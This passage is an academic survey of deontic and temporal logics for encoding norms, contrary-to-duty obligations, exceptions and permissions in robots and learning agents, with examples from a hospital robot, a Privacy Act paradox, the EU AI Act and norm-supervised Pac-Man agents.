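The method fails when someone breaks one duty and fulfils the other at the same moment. Prakken and Sergot make this point about gentle murder. They also give an example that involves no actions, in which a holiday cottage must have no fence, but any fence it does have must be white. A similar case consists of four sentences: the cottage should have no dog; if there is no dog, there should be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there should be a warning sign; and there is a dog. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that these four sentences are inconsistent in a range of systems that combine times with dyadic obligations.

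These systems treat the present as settled and make whatever is settled obligatory. If a dog is there now, it ought to be there now, and this alone contradicts the ban on dogs. The systems therefore cannot represent a duty that someone is violating now. Chisholm's own story also fits them poorly, because Jones would probably phone his neighbours before setting out.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish two kinds of duty instead. Ideal duties depend on what the agent could still do, whatever they have decided, while actual duties take the agent's decisions as fixed. If someone has decided to break a promise, they ideally ought to keep it and not apologise, but they actually ought to apologise. The distinction does not depend on timing, so it handles the dog and the sign as well as the promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people cannot get rid of a duty just by deciding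 to violate it. A robot that followed only its actual duties could escape the ward rule by deciding to break it, even while still outside the door.

Saint Croix and Thomason (2014) argue that Chisholm's paradox has no single solution because it combines several problems, including how to express conditional duties and how an unconditional "ought" depends on context. The repairs support this view, since Hansson's ranking determines what the robot should do given an entry, but the designer still has to decide when an entry counts as given.

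### Chains of reparation

*Logic of Violations* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2006) puts the order into the norm itself by introducing a connective, ⊗, that links a duty to the duties that repair its violation. In the chain a ⊗ b ⊗ c, a is obligatory. If someone violates a, b becomes obligatory, and fulfilling b makes up for the violation. If they violate b too, c becomes obligatory. For the hospital, the chain could be "stay out of the ward", "notify a nurse" and "record the entry at the end of the shift".

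The later links in such a chain are compensatory obligations. Someone who fulfils one has still broken the original rule, but the outcome counts as lawful and less than ideal. Governatori calls such conduct weakly compliant. If notifying a nurse compensates for an entry, t1 is fully compliant with the ward rule, t2 is weakly compliant and t3 is not compliant. He accepts that some duties arise from a violation without legally compensating for it. A driver who injures somebody must stop and help, but doing so does not make the injury lawful.

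Governatori also defines a version of ⊗ for traces. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ holds at every position, or if φ fails at some position and ψ holds then or later. Ordinary LTL can express this, and for the robot the formula is

G ¬w ∨ F(w ∧ F n)

This formula is true of t1, t2 and false of t3, so it does not distinguish full from weak compliance. It is also too permissive. If the robot enters at minute 5, notifies a nurse at minute 6, then enters again at minute 10 and tells nobody, the formula is still true, whereas G(w → F n) is false. Governatori presents the definition only as a simple device for his argument, so these faults do not count against chains in general.

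It is unclear how much the connective ⊗ adds to ordinary deontic operators. *A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) translates a substantial fragment of the logic of ⊗ into classical modal logic, which suggests that ⊗ is mainly a convenient notation within that fragment.

### Doing the same with ranked formulas

Hansson's definition and reparation chains both rank imperfect situations. A designer can do the same in LTL with an ordered list, G ¬w followed by G(w → F n). The first formula entails the second, which made their conjunction useless, but in an ordered list this entailment produces three ranks, from best to worst: no entry (t1 and t4), an entry that the robot reports (t2), and an entry that it does not report (t3 and t5).

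Suppose a planner treats the list as a lexicographic order. In the example of the slipping wheels, G ¬w has a probability of 0.95 whether or not the robot reports its accidents, while G(w → F n) has a probability of 1 if it reports them and 0.95 if it does not, so the robot notifies a nurse after an accident.

The same approach works for the philosophers' puzzles. For Jones, the list could be g followed by g ↔ t, "he tells his neighbours if and only if he goes". It ranks the four possibilities as follows:

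1. He goes and tells his neighbours.
2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home after telling them he is coming.

By Hansson's definition, Jones ought to go. He ought to tell his neighbours given that he goes, and ought not to tell them given that he does not go. For the cottage, the list is "no dog" followed by "a sign if and only if there is a dog". This list does not need to mention times. For murder, the list is "no murder" followed by "no murder that is not gentle".

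If the ranking has finitely many ranks and LTL can describe the traces in each rank, contrary-to-duty obligations require several formulas and an order on them, but not a new kind of formula.

The order does not determine whether t2 is lawful, because it ranks t1 above t2 and t2 above t3 whether or not notifying a nurse makes up for the entry. It also does not distinguish a breach from an outcome that is merely less good, such as a slow delivery that breaks no rule. A designer can add this information by marking one formula on the list as the standard of lawfulness. The standard is G(w → F n) if notification compensates for an entry, and G ¬w otherwise.

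Someone also has to work out the ranking. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) show what this involves in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. They use answer set programming, in which a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy all the rules of a logic program. They write duties as weak constraints, each with a weight and a priority level. The solver adds up the weights of the violations at each level and compares the totals lexicographically, much like a rulebook that uses weights among rules of equal rank.

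One of their tests adds an exception to the rules about fences, allowing a cottage by the sea to have a fence. When they specify that the cottage is by the sea and has a fence, the program correctly does not conclude that the fence must be white. This works because they realised that the exception to the ban must also apply to the rule about colour, and wrote it into both constraints. They did that part of the legal reasoning themselves, and the solver then found the best outcome under the ranking.

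The example also shows how a contrary-to-duty obligation differs from an exception. Governatori and Rotolo describe it as a special kind of exception, but Hatschka and colleagues point out that "a fence is allowed if it is white" loses part of the original ban. Painting the fence white improves matters, but there should still be no fence, whereas a fence by the sea is allowed. In their own program, a hard rule excludes any answer set in which the agent does something forbidden. Once the cottage has a fence, the ban therefore no longer appears in the answer set, and only the penalty distinguishes the violation from an exception.

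Hard constraints without an order bring back the original problem. Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, represent duties as constraints that reject any possible world where the duty fails, and report that this resolves the paradoxes of deontic logic. O(p → q) and p → O q then become the same constraint, differing only in whether p has to hold in the ideal world or the actual one. The designer has to keep these worlds separate, because if the ban on entry and the duty to notify constrain the same world, the robot never enters in that world and has nothing to report.

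### Correcting a faulty AI system under EU law

The European Union's AI Act includes duties of this kind. Article 16 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that their systems meet the Act's requirements. If a provider believes or has reason to believe that a system it has put on the market does not conform to the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) identifies the Article 20 duty as a contrary-to-duty obligation and restates it in Chisholm's form.

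1. High-risk systems ought to comply with the requirements.
2. It ought to be that if a system does not comply, its provider takes corrective action.
3. If a system complies, its provider must not take corrective action.
4. The system does not comply.

Let c stand for "the system complies" and a for "the provider takes corrective action". In LTL, G c entails G(¬c → F a), so the duty to correct adds nothing to G c, just as with the duty to notify a nurse. Standard deontic logic has the same problem if the translation follows the wording of the four sentences. The duty to correct becomes O(¬c → a), which follows from O c, and the four formulas do not entail O a. If the designer instead writes the duty as ¬c → O a and the rule for compliant systems as O(c → ¬a), the four formulas contradict each other.

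Lawniczak and Benzmüller use Carmo and Jones's logic instead. They used a proof assistant, a program for checking formal proofs, to encode a similar example in which a provider whose system does not comply has to inform the authorities. The software found a model of the rules, which shows that they are consistent, and derived the duty to inform.

The sentence about compliant systems is the weakest part of the restatement, because Article 20 does not forbid providers from improving a system that already complies. Lawniczak and Benzmüller acknowledge in a footnote that "need not" may be a better reading than "must not". That reading removes the contradiction in standard deontic logic, but the logic still implies that the system ought to comply and that the provider ought to correct it for not complying. The LTL problem remains because it does not depend on this sentence.

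A ranked list can start with G c, followed by a formula that requires the provider to correct every failure. The word "immediately" requires a deadline, since F a allows any delay. The duty also depends on what the provider believes or has reason to believe, so it can apply even if the system complies, and it may not apply to a provider who has no reason to suspect a failure. A faithful formula therefore needs a proposition for "the provider has reason to believe that the system does not comply", and someone has to decide when it is true. Article 20 leaves open whether prompt correction makes up for the original failure, so it does not settle which formula on the list should separate lawful from unlawful conduct.

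Sometimes the duty falls on someone other than the violator. Under Article 36, if an organisation that assesses AI systems no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, the national authority that approved it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. A single ranking can put prompt action by the authority above inaction, but it does not specify who has to act. If the designer gives the organisation and the authority separate lists, the authority's list can require it to act after the organisation's failure without treating that failure as a violation by the authority.

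## Exceptions and permissions

A hospital that bans its robot from the quiet ward can conclude that the robot must be outside the ward at noon. If the hospital then adds a rule permitting entry in an emergency, and an emergency call is active at noon, it has to withdraw that conclusion. Logicians call such reasoning defeasible because new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable without it. A robot that enters under the emergency rule has not broken the ban, so there is no violation to repair.

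LTL is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Baral and Zhao (2008), in *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics that Facilitate Elaboration Tolerant Revision of Goals*, state the property as follows:

if f₁ ⊨ f₂, then f₁ ∧ f₃ ⊨ f₂

Here f₁ ⊨ f₂ means that every trace satisfying f₁ also satisfies f₂. G ¬w entails that the robot is outside the ward at noon, and G ¬w conjoined with any other formula still entails it. An added formula can only exclude traces, whereas a permission has to readmit traces that the ban excluded.

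### The cost of revising a formula

The usual workaround is to replace G ¬w with G(¬e → ¬w), "whenever no emergency call is active, the robot is outside the ward". This formula handles new facts, because each trace records when a call is active, but it doesn't handle new norms, since the designer had to delete the old formula to add the exception.

Suppose the hospital later adds two more norms, each of which changes the ban. During an outbreak of infection (o), the robot must stay out even in an emergency. But a disinfected robot (s) may answer an emergency call even during an outbreak.

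| Latest norm | The ban in LTL |
|---|---|
| The robot must stay out | G ¬w |
| An emergency permits entry | G(¬e → ¬w) |
| An outbreak suspends that permission | G((¬e ∨ o) → ¬w) |
| A disinfected robot may enter in an emergency anyway | G((¬e ∨ (o ∧ ¬s)) → ¬w) |

The outbreak rule is the easiest of the three changes. It only forbids something, so the designer could keep G(¬e → ¬w) and add G(o → ¬w). The designer has to change existing formulas only for the two permissions.

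The designer has more formulas to rewrite if other norms depend on the ban. Suppose the robot must not use the ward's lift while entry is forbidden, and must notify a nurse after a forbidden entry. The designer must then rewrite three formulas to add the emergency permission. The outbreak rule adds three more formulas, which the designer must rewrite to add the permission for disinfected robots.

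The designer can avoid most of this by introducing a proposition q, "entry is permitted", and defining it once:

G(q ↔ (e ∧ (¬o ∨ s)))

The ban becomes G(w → q), the lift rule becomes G(l → q), where l means that the robot uses the lift, and the duty to notify becomes G((w ∧ ¬q) → F n). Each new norm now changes only the definition of q. But the designer still has to replace that definition rather than add to it, because ↔ rules out any ground for permission that the definition doesn't list.

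### Adding exceptions without deleting rules

Baral and Zhao designed two extensions of LTL that let people add exceptions as separate statements. *Non-monotonic Temporal Logics for Goal Specification* motivates the earlier one, N-LTL, with the example of an agent that must always keep p true and later learns that p may be false under certain conditions. Users of N-LTL had to declare in advance what type of exception a rule could have. The later language, ER-LTL, removes this requirement and allows exceptions to exceptions.

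Baral and Zhao motivate ER-LTL with an example in which John asks an office robot for coffee. He then remembers that the coffee machine may be broken, and says that tea will do if it is. A colleague tells him that a new machine may have arrived, so he asks for coffee after all if it has arrived. Finally, he remembers that he takes extra sugar in tea. John could cancel his instructions and start again each time, but this would take longer, and the robot might already be on its way.

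An ER-LTL rule states that if one formula is true, another should normally be true as well. It also has a label under which later rules can list exceptions. For the hospital, the rules could be:

- At every moment, the robot is normally outside the ward, with exceptions listed under r1.
- Under r1: in an emergency, nothing is required, with exceptions listed under r2.
- Under r2: in an outbreak, the robot is outside the ward.

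An algorithm translates this list into LTL, starting with the innermost exception. It combines the last two rules into "in an emergency without an outbreak, nothing is required" and "in an emergency with an outbreak, the robot is outside the ward". Then it merges these with the ban:

G((¬e → ¬w) ∧ ((e ∧ o) → ¬w))

This is equivalent to the third formula in the table. The user only had to add a rule, and the algorithm rewrote the formula.

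Baral and Zhao distinguish weak exceptions, which cancel a requirement, from strong ones, which require the opposite. "An emergency permits entry" is a weak exception, while "in an emergency, the robot must enter" is a strong one. The user also has to attach each exception to the right part of the formula. Attaching "if there is an emergency at some point" to the whole formula G ¬w, instead of to what it requires at each moment, gives F e ∨ G ¬w. A single emergency then lifts the ban for the entire trace, including the time before the emergency.

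Every finished list of ER-LTL rules has an equivalent LTL formula, as long as no exception depends on itself. But LTL has no way to add an exception without rewriting the existing formula, which matters when several people maintain the norms or when the norms change often. ER-LTL allows such additions, but its translation into LTL treats the exceptions listed so far as the only ones. Most people would excuse the robot for entering the ward to escape a fire, but it counts as a violation in both languages until somebody adds that exception.

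Answer set programming offers similar flexibility. Gupta and colleagues name constraints so that separate rules can disable them. In their example, someone who borrows a car has to return it with the same battery charge, unless the battery needs replacing. A similar mechanism disables the duty to return the car if it is wrecked. The program therefore distinguishes an exception from a violation only by the names the programmer gives the conditions.

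### Permission as more than the absence of a ban

A permission is hard to write in LTL. "The robot may enter or stay out" translates literally to w ∨ ¬w, which is always true and so excludes no trace. A permission has an effect only through the prohibitions it overrides and the other norms that depend on it.

*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) uses the traditional distinction between weak and strong permission. An act is weakly permitted if the rules do not forbid it, and strongly permitted if they explicitly allow it. A strong permission can matter even before any ban exists, because it can prevent a later ban from applying. If the hospital guarantees that night nurses may send the robot into the ward, a general ban adopted next year need not remove that right.

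A formula such as G(¬e → ¬w) captures weak permission indirectly, since some traces that satisfy it include an entry during an emergency. But it doesn't distinguish an act the hospital has explicitly allowed from one its rules never mention.

### The Privacy Act paradox

This gap causes trouble when one norm depends on what another permits. Governatori's invented Privacy Act, which he based on Australian privacy law, has three sections:

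1. Nobody may collect personal information unless a court order authorises it.
2. Anyone who collects personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose a company without a court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the collection of personal information but does not permit it. Section 3 therefore forbade the company to collect medical information, and nothing excuses that violation.

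In an LTL translation of the Act, c means that there is a court order, p means that the company collects personal information, x means that it destroys this information, and m means that it collects medical information. Governatori writes a prohibition as "always not", so the ban on collecting personal information is G ¬p. Deontic logic usually defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", so permission to collect personal information is ¬G ¬p, which is equivalent to F p.

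His first attempt contradicts itself whenever there is a court order, because it contains both G ¬p and F p. He removes the contradiction by adding "if there is no court order" to the ban, the same workaround as for the emergency. He also uses his connective ⊗ to make destroying the information compensate for collecting it. The company's conduct satisfies all four resulting formulas.

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why the company satisfies it |
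|---|---|---|
| ¬c → (¬p ⊗ x) | Without an order, collecting personal information is forbidden, and destroying it compensates | It destroys the information |
| c → F p | An order permits collecting personal information | It has no order |
| G ¬p → G ¬m | If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information | It does collect personal information |
| F p → F m | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information | It collects both |

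Under the formulas, the company has complied with the Act. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate lawyers, high court judges and law professors. All said without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this only a "pseudo empirical validation" and notes that a court would have to settle the question. The check supports his reading of the Act, which hardly anyone would dispute, but it doesn't show whether LTL can express that reading.

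The formulas also classify some lawful conduct as a violation. A company that obtains a court order and decides not to use it violates c → F p. Worse, a company that collects personal information without an order, destroys it and never collects medical information violates F p → F m. The Act excuses this company, but the company could satisfy the formulas only by collecting medical information as well.

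### Three formulas that classify every run

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the paradox discredits this translation, not LTL. Permission to collect information does not imply that anyone will collect it. The third formula in the table fails for a similar reason. It was meant to apply when collecting personal information is forbidden, but it applies only when nobody collects any.

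They translate the Act by describing which traces of the company's conduct, called runs, belong to each level of compliance.

| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(c ∨ (¬c ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬m)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬c ∧ p) ∧ G((¬c ∧ p) → F x) ∧ G(¬c → ¬m) |
| Violating | F(¬c ∧ (m ∨ (p ∧ ¬F x))) |

In a fully compliant run, the company collects nothing without a court order. In a weakly compliant run, it collects personal information without an order at least once, destroys information after every such collection, and never collects medical information without an order. In a violating run, it collects medical information without an order, or collects personal information without an order and never destroys it.

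Alechina and colleagues state that every possible run satisfies exactly one of the formulas. Three questions are enough to check this.

1. Does the company ever collect medical information without an order? If so, the run satisfies only the formula for violations.
2. If not, does it ever collect personal information without an order? If it does not, the run satisfies only the formula for full compliance.
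3. If it does, does it destroy information at or after every such collection? If so, the run satisfies only the formula for weak compliance. If not, it satisfies only the formula for violations.

In Governatori's example, the company collected medical information without an order, so the run is a violation under the formulas, which matches the lawyers' verdict.

These formulas still simplify the Act, as Alechina and colleagues mention. Section 2 requires the company to destroy the information before accessing it, but F x is also true if the company reads everything first. They suggest "not read until destroyed" as a better condition, which LTL can express with U. They also point out that a real law would set a deadline for destroying the information.

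### Who did the legal reasoning

Governatori anticipated this kind of reply, objecting that people have to do the legal reasoning before they can write such formulas and that the check is then uninformative.

The objection that the check is uninformative holds only if the designer derives the formulas from the system being checked. Alechina and colleagues derived theirs from the Act, without reference to any particular company, so a company could check its own procedures against them and find a violation it had missed.

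The objection about legal reasoning is harder to answer. Section 3 makes the ban on medical information depend on whether the company is permitted to collect personal information, but the formula G(¬c → ¬m) has no term for permission. Alechina and colleagues had to infer that only a court order gives this permission and that destroying the information does not, which is the inference the example was designed to test.

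It also has to be repeated when the law changes. Suppose the legislature allows research hospitals to collect personal information. Section 3 then lets them collect medical information too, although its wording stays the same. The designer has to replace all six occurrences of c in the three formulas with "court order or research hospital". As with the hospital robot, a defined proposition q for "permitted to collect personal information" would reduce this to one change. G(¬q → ¬m) would then follow the wording of section 3, although someone would still have to work out how to define q.

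The three formulas also don't rank the classes. "Weakly compliant" is a label outside the logic, and switching the labels would leave the formulas unchanged. To choose between a weakly compliant run and a violating one, a planner would need an ordered list of formulas, such as G(¬c → (¬p ∧ ¬m)) followed by G(¬c → (¬m ∧ (p → F x))). The first is true of the fully compliant runs and the second of all runs that are at least weakly compliant, so the list ranks all three classes.

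Governatori traces the paradox to a problem that affects more than LTL. If compensation makes a violation lawful overall, some lawful runs contain that violation. Any logic that defines an act as permitted when it occurs in at least one lawful run will then treat the violation as permitted, and everything that depends on the permission will follow. He says the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic, and conjectures that other logics that define permission this way have versions of it. A ranking of runs avoids the paradox if "permitted" means "occurs in at least one of the best runs". Without a court order, the company collects no personal information in any of the best runs, so collecting it is not permitted even if the company compensates for it.

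### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic derives obligations and permissions from rules that can override one another. In the version by Governatori and colleagues, a rule consists of conditions, an arrow and a conclusion. The arrow ⇒O introduces an obligation and ⇒P a permission. A superiority relation records which rule wins when two rules conflict. For the hospital, the rules could be:

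- r1: ⇒O ¬w (the robot must stay out)
- r2: e ⇒P w (an emergency permits entry), stronger than r1
- r3: o ⇒O ¬w (in an outbreak, the robot must stay out), stronger than r2

On an ordinary day only r1 applies, so entry is forbidden. In an emergency, r2 also applies and defeats r1, which gives the robot a strong permission to enter. If there is also an outbreak, r3 defeats r2 and entry is forbidden again. The hospital can add r3 and its priority without changing the other rules.

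A rule that permits an action conflicts with a rule that forbids it, but not with a rule that permits the opposite, since the robot may be allowed both to enter and to stay out. Governatori and colleagues explain why an exception should not be another obligation. Suppose U-turns are forbidden at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the exception were an obligation that overrode the ban, drivers who saw the sign would have to make a U-turn.

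The logic also has defeaters, which are rules that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. A defeater could block the ban on driving on a polluted weekend if there is an emergency. Governatori and colleagues find that defeaters have nearly the same effect as permission rules, except that a permission rule can contain an ordered list of options. Their example is US copyright law, which entitles the owner of a work to actual damages by default but lets the owner choose statutory damages instead. If another norm forbids one option on the list, the logic moves to the next.

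When two rules conflict and neither is stronger, the logic draws neither conclusion. Suppose one rule bans vehicles from a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and nobody has ranked the two. Entering is then neither forbidden nor obligatory, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. This cautious reasoning may still lead to incautious conduct. If the hospital forgot to rank r3 against r2, a robot that treated weak permission as sufficient reason to act could enter the ward during an outbreak.

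The Privacy Act fits this format almost section by section:

- a1: ⇒O ¬p ⊗ x (collecting personal information is forbidden, and destroying it compensates)
- a2: c ⇒P p (a court order permits collecting it), stronger than a1
- a3: ⇒O ¬m (collecting medical information is forbidden)
- a4: P p ⇒P m (a permission to collect personal information extends to medical information), stronger than a3

Rule a4 applies when the company is permitted to collect personal information (P p), not whenever it collects it. In Governatori's example there is no court order, so a2 does not apply and P p does not follow. The company compensates for violating a1 by destroying the personal information, but this does not trigger a4, and a3 still forbids it to collect medical information. The designer does not have to work out in advance that compensating for a violation does not make the act permitted. If the legislature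 exempts research hospitals, the designer adds one rule that permits them to collect personal information and ranks it above a1. The permission to collect medical information then follows from a4.

Governatori and colleagues apply the same structure to section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids engaging in credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. They write the penalty as compensation for a violation, and add a stronger rule under which a licence permits the activities. The exception fits well, but treating the penalty as compensation is more doubtful, because the section also provides for up to two years in prison, which suggests that paying a penalty does not make the conduct acceptable.

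The time needed to work out what is obligatory and permitted grows linearly with the size of the rule set, so a supervisor program could repeat the calculation at every step. But the rules above concern one situation at a time. Planning a robot's route also requires knowing how long each norm lasts and how the robot's actions affect the norms that apply later.

### Norms over time

Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025), in *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, combine exceptions with temporal operators in Deontic Temporal Equilibrium Logic (DeoTEL). They point out that existing temporal versions of defeasible logic, by contrast, reason about particular time points or intervals and lack an implemented theorem prover.

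DeoTEL has two kinds of negation. Explicit negation means there is evidence that a statement is false, while default negation means only that there is no evidence that it is true. Applied to "parking is forbidden", explicit negation gives a strong permission to park and default negation gives a weak one. A norm with exceptions can then take the form "unless there is an explicit permission to enter, the robot must stay out". If the hospital later adds a rule explicitly permitting entry in an emergency, the ban no longer follows during one.

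For this to work, a permission must hold only when there is a reason for it. The logic therefore accepts a trace only if it satisfies all the rules and every statement in it has support. This means that removing any statements from the trace, while keeping the default assumptions fixed, would break at least one rule. A trace with an unsupported permission is therefore rejected. Soldà and colleagues call the accepted traces equilibrium models.

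They test the logic on a set of pandemic rules adapted from Chisholm's paradox:

- Anyone who tests positive must stay in quarantine until they test negative.
- Anyone who tests positive while in quarantine must report their quarantine before they test negative.
- Anyone who is violating quarantine must not report that they are in quarantine.

Suppose someone tests positive in quarantine, puts off the report and then goes out. If they test negative while they are out, they are both obliged to report their quarantine and forbidden to do so. Whether or not they report, they violate one of the two norms. In standard deontic logic, this conflict is a contradiction. DeoTEL weakens the consistency axiom so that an act can be both obligatory and forbidden, but only once the trace determines whether the person does it. The weakened axiom also lets DeoTEL represent the gentle murder paradox without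 a contradiction.

Soldà and colleagues use "repeaters" to carry a norm from one moment to the next until a deadline or a cancellation. The duty to stay in quarantine therefore still applies after someone breaks it by going out, whereas a single violation makes G ¬w permanently false. Other rules can impose a fine for the violation, payable by the end of the month, or cancel the duty when the lockdown ends.

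Another rule permits people to leave quarantine in an emergency until the emergency is over. The hospital could likewise make a permission last until the robot has left the ward, so that it does not lapse while the robot is halfway across. But to add the emergency exception, Soldà and colleagues first replace the original quarantine rule with one that applies "unless you are explicitly permitted to do otherwise". Whoever writes a norm therefore has to decide in advance whether permissions may override it, though not what those permissions will be.

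Unusually, the logic treats an obligation to do a or b as equivalent to either an obligation to do a or an obligation to do b. This avoids Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. But it also makes some ordinary duties hard to express. If the hospital requires the robot to use the east or the west lift, it probably does not mean that one particular lift is obligatory.

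### Translating the norms back into LTL

DeoTEL's expressive power makes it computationally demanding. Soldà and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of DeoTEL formulas has an equilibrium model is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the length of the formulas. The corresponding problem for LTL, deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula, is PSPACE-complete, so memory needs to grow only polynomially.

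Soldà and colleagues also identify a fragment of DeoTEL that has an LTL encoding of polynomial size. In this fragment, future events can't determine what holds now, each rule has only one conclusion, without "or", and no statement may support itself through a chain of rules. They report that the fragment covers all the examples in their paper, as well as classical planning problems with norms.

The encoding uses a technique called completion. For each statement, it collects all the rules that have that statement as their conclusion, and requires the statement to be true exactly when at least one of those rules applies. If the only rule for permission is "an emergency without an outbreak permits entry", completion gives, in simplified form,

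G(q ↔ (e ∧ ¬o))

The hospital's designer had to write this kind of definition by hand. The resulting LTL formula has separate propositions for "entry is permitted", "entry is forbidden" and "the robot is in the ward". A permission therefore doesn't have to be translated as F w, and a ban can stay in force after the robot has broken it.

The encoding supports Alechina and colleagues' view that LTL can express norms with exceptions, permissions and duties after violations, and it shows that for this fragment the formulas need not become exponentially long. It also weakens Governatori's objection that people have to do the reasoning first, because a program can apply the exceptions and construct the formula. But the program does this outside LTL, using a logic that can withdraw conclusions. When the norms change, it has to construct the formula again. Soldà and colleagues have not yet implemented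 the logic, so there are no running times to show how well this works for a large body of norms. (Chesani and co-authors have studied the opposite translation: Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compliance*, turn any LTL formula into a logic program that classifies the same traces as compliant, but they leave obligations and permissions aside.)

People still have to interpret the law before they write the rules. Suppose the ban in section 1 of the Privacy Act did not apply to charities. A charity would then have a weak permission to collect personal information but no strong one. Whether it could collect medical information under section 3 would depend on which kind of permission the legislature meant, and the rules produce different results depending on which kind the designer writes into a4.

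## Norms inside learning agents

One way to make a learning agent follow norms is to check each action against them and block the forbidden ones. Another is to penalise violations during training, so that the agent learns to avoid them. Researchers have tried both with defeasible deontic logic, mostly in simple games.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

In 2021, Emery Neufeld and co-authors built a normative supervisor, a program that removes forbidden actions from a trained agent's options. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) explains how it works. At every step, the supervisor translates the norms and the facts about the current state into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover determines which actions the norms forbid. The agent then takes the remaining action it values most. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor allows only the actions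 that violate the least. The supervisor needs labels for the states, as LTL does, but no model of what each action leads to.

Besides obligations and permissions, the rules include constitutive norms, which specify that one thing counts as another. Suppose drivers must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. A program can treat the permission as an exception only if it also has a rule that turning right counts as proceeding.

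The test used the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player eats all the food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After Pac-Man eats a larger "power pellet", the ghosts become scared for a while and he can eat them for extra points. The researchers forbade a "vegan" Pac-Man from eating ghosts. In Neufeld's 2022 tests of 1,000 games each, an ordinary trained agent ate 1.67 ghosts per game. With the supervisor, it ate 0.04 and still won 91% of its games, but its average score fell from 1,546 to 1,216. If a ghost is worth 200 points, as in the smaller version below, the uneaten ghosts explain almost all of the drop.

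Most of the ghosts Pac-Man still ate were hard to avoid. Pac-Man can be trapped between two scared ghosts, or reach a power pellet at the same moment as a ghost. A filter cannot prevent Pac-Man from being trapped because it checks only the next move. Neufeld compares the filter to a car that detects a road is private only on reaching it, and then has to turn back.

### Turning verdicts into penalties

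To make the agent plan ahead, Neufeld used the prover during training. The agent receives a penalty for an action if the prover can show that it is forbidden in the current state, and 0 otherwise. The agent learns separate estimates of its future penalties and game score. Neufeld compared two ways of combining these estimates, a weighted sum and thresholded lexicographic learning with the penalties ranked first.

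The smaller game had a 5 × 3 grid, one ghost and 11 food pellets. The agent gained 500 points for winning, and lost 500 for losing and 1 for each step. The ban on eating the ghost was indirect. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. After 9,000 training games, the weighted and lexicographic agents had learned the same policy, so the table shows them together.

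| Agent | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Trained with penalties | no | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Trained with penalties | yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the violations but ruined the play of the ordinary agent, which had learned a strategy that relied on eating the ghost. Training with penalties kept the score high but left one violation in every seven games. Adding the supervisor to this training removed nearly all of these violations and raised the win rate, so most of them were avoidable. The agents had therefore not learned the policy with the fewest violations, which both methods should find in theory.

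Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies minimise expected penalties, so it does not affect which policy the lexicographic agent chooses. The weighted agent's choice, however, depends on the penalty multiplied by its weight. A designer who makes the penalty ten times smaller has to make the weight ten times larger to keep the same behaviour.

In the full maze, the agents could not store a value for every state, so they estimated values from a few features. The weighted agent ate 0.034 ghosts per game without the supervisor and 0.021 with it. The lexicographic agent stayed at its starting position, where it could not violate any norm.

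Neufeld also added a permission to eat blue ghosts without deleting the duty of benevolence. In the small game, agents trained under the new norms played the same way as the ordinary agent. In the full maze, the weighted agent still avoided both ghosts, because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. Once Neufeld gave each colour its own feature, the weighted agent ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. The ordinary agent with the supervisor ate 0.831 blue ghosts and no orange ones per game, without needing new features. A supervisor can therefore apply a revised norm immediately, whereas an agent that has learned the old norm needs retraining, and its features may lack the information required to learn the new one.

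The penalties handle contrary-to-duty obligations badly. Suppose the agent ought to do a, and if it doesn't, it ought to do b rather than c. Strict rules also allow only one action at a time, so the obligation to do a forbids both b and c. These rules override the duty to do b, and the agent receives the same penalty for b as for c. Neufeld suggests penalties that depend on how much of the norm set an action violates. The penalties also give the agent no reason to avoid conflicts between norms, because it receives no penalty if it obeys the stronger norm, even when its own earlier choices caused the conflict.

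### The same game with weak constraints

Hatschka and colleagues replaced the theorem prover with an answer set program whose weak constraints represent the norms. They used the same game software and trained the agent on 250 games. The table compares their results from 1,000 games with those published for the original supervisor. A "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one.

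| Norms | Method | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts per game | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Original supervisor | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.023 / 0.020 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | Weak constraints | 91.2% | 1,217 | 0.013 / 0.018 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | Original supervisor | 94.0% | 1,414 | 0.010 / 0.790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | Weak constraints | 90.6% | 1,366 | 0.001 / 0.788 | 6.5 s |
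| Weak vegan | Weak constraints | 89.9% | 1,204 | 0.002 / 0.043 | 6.7 s |

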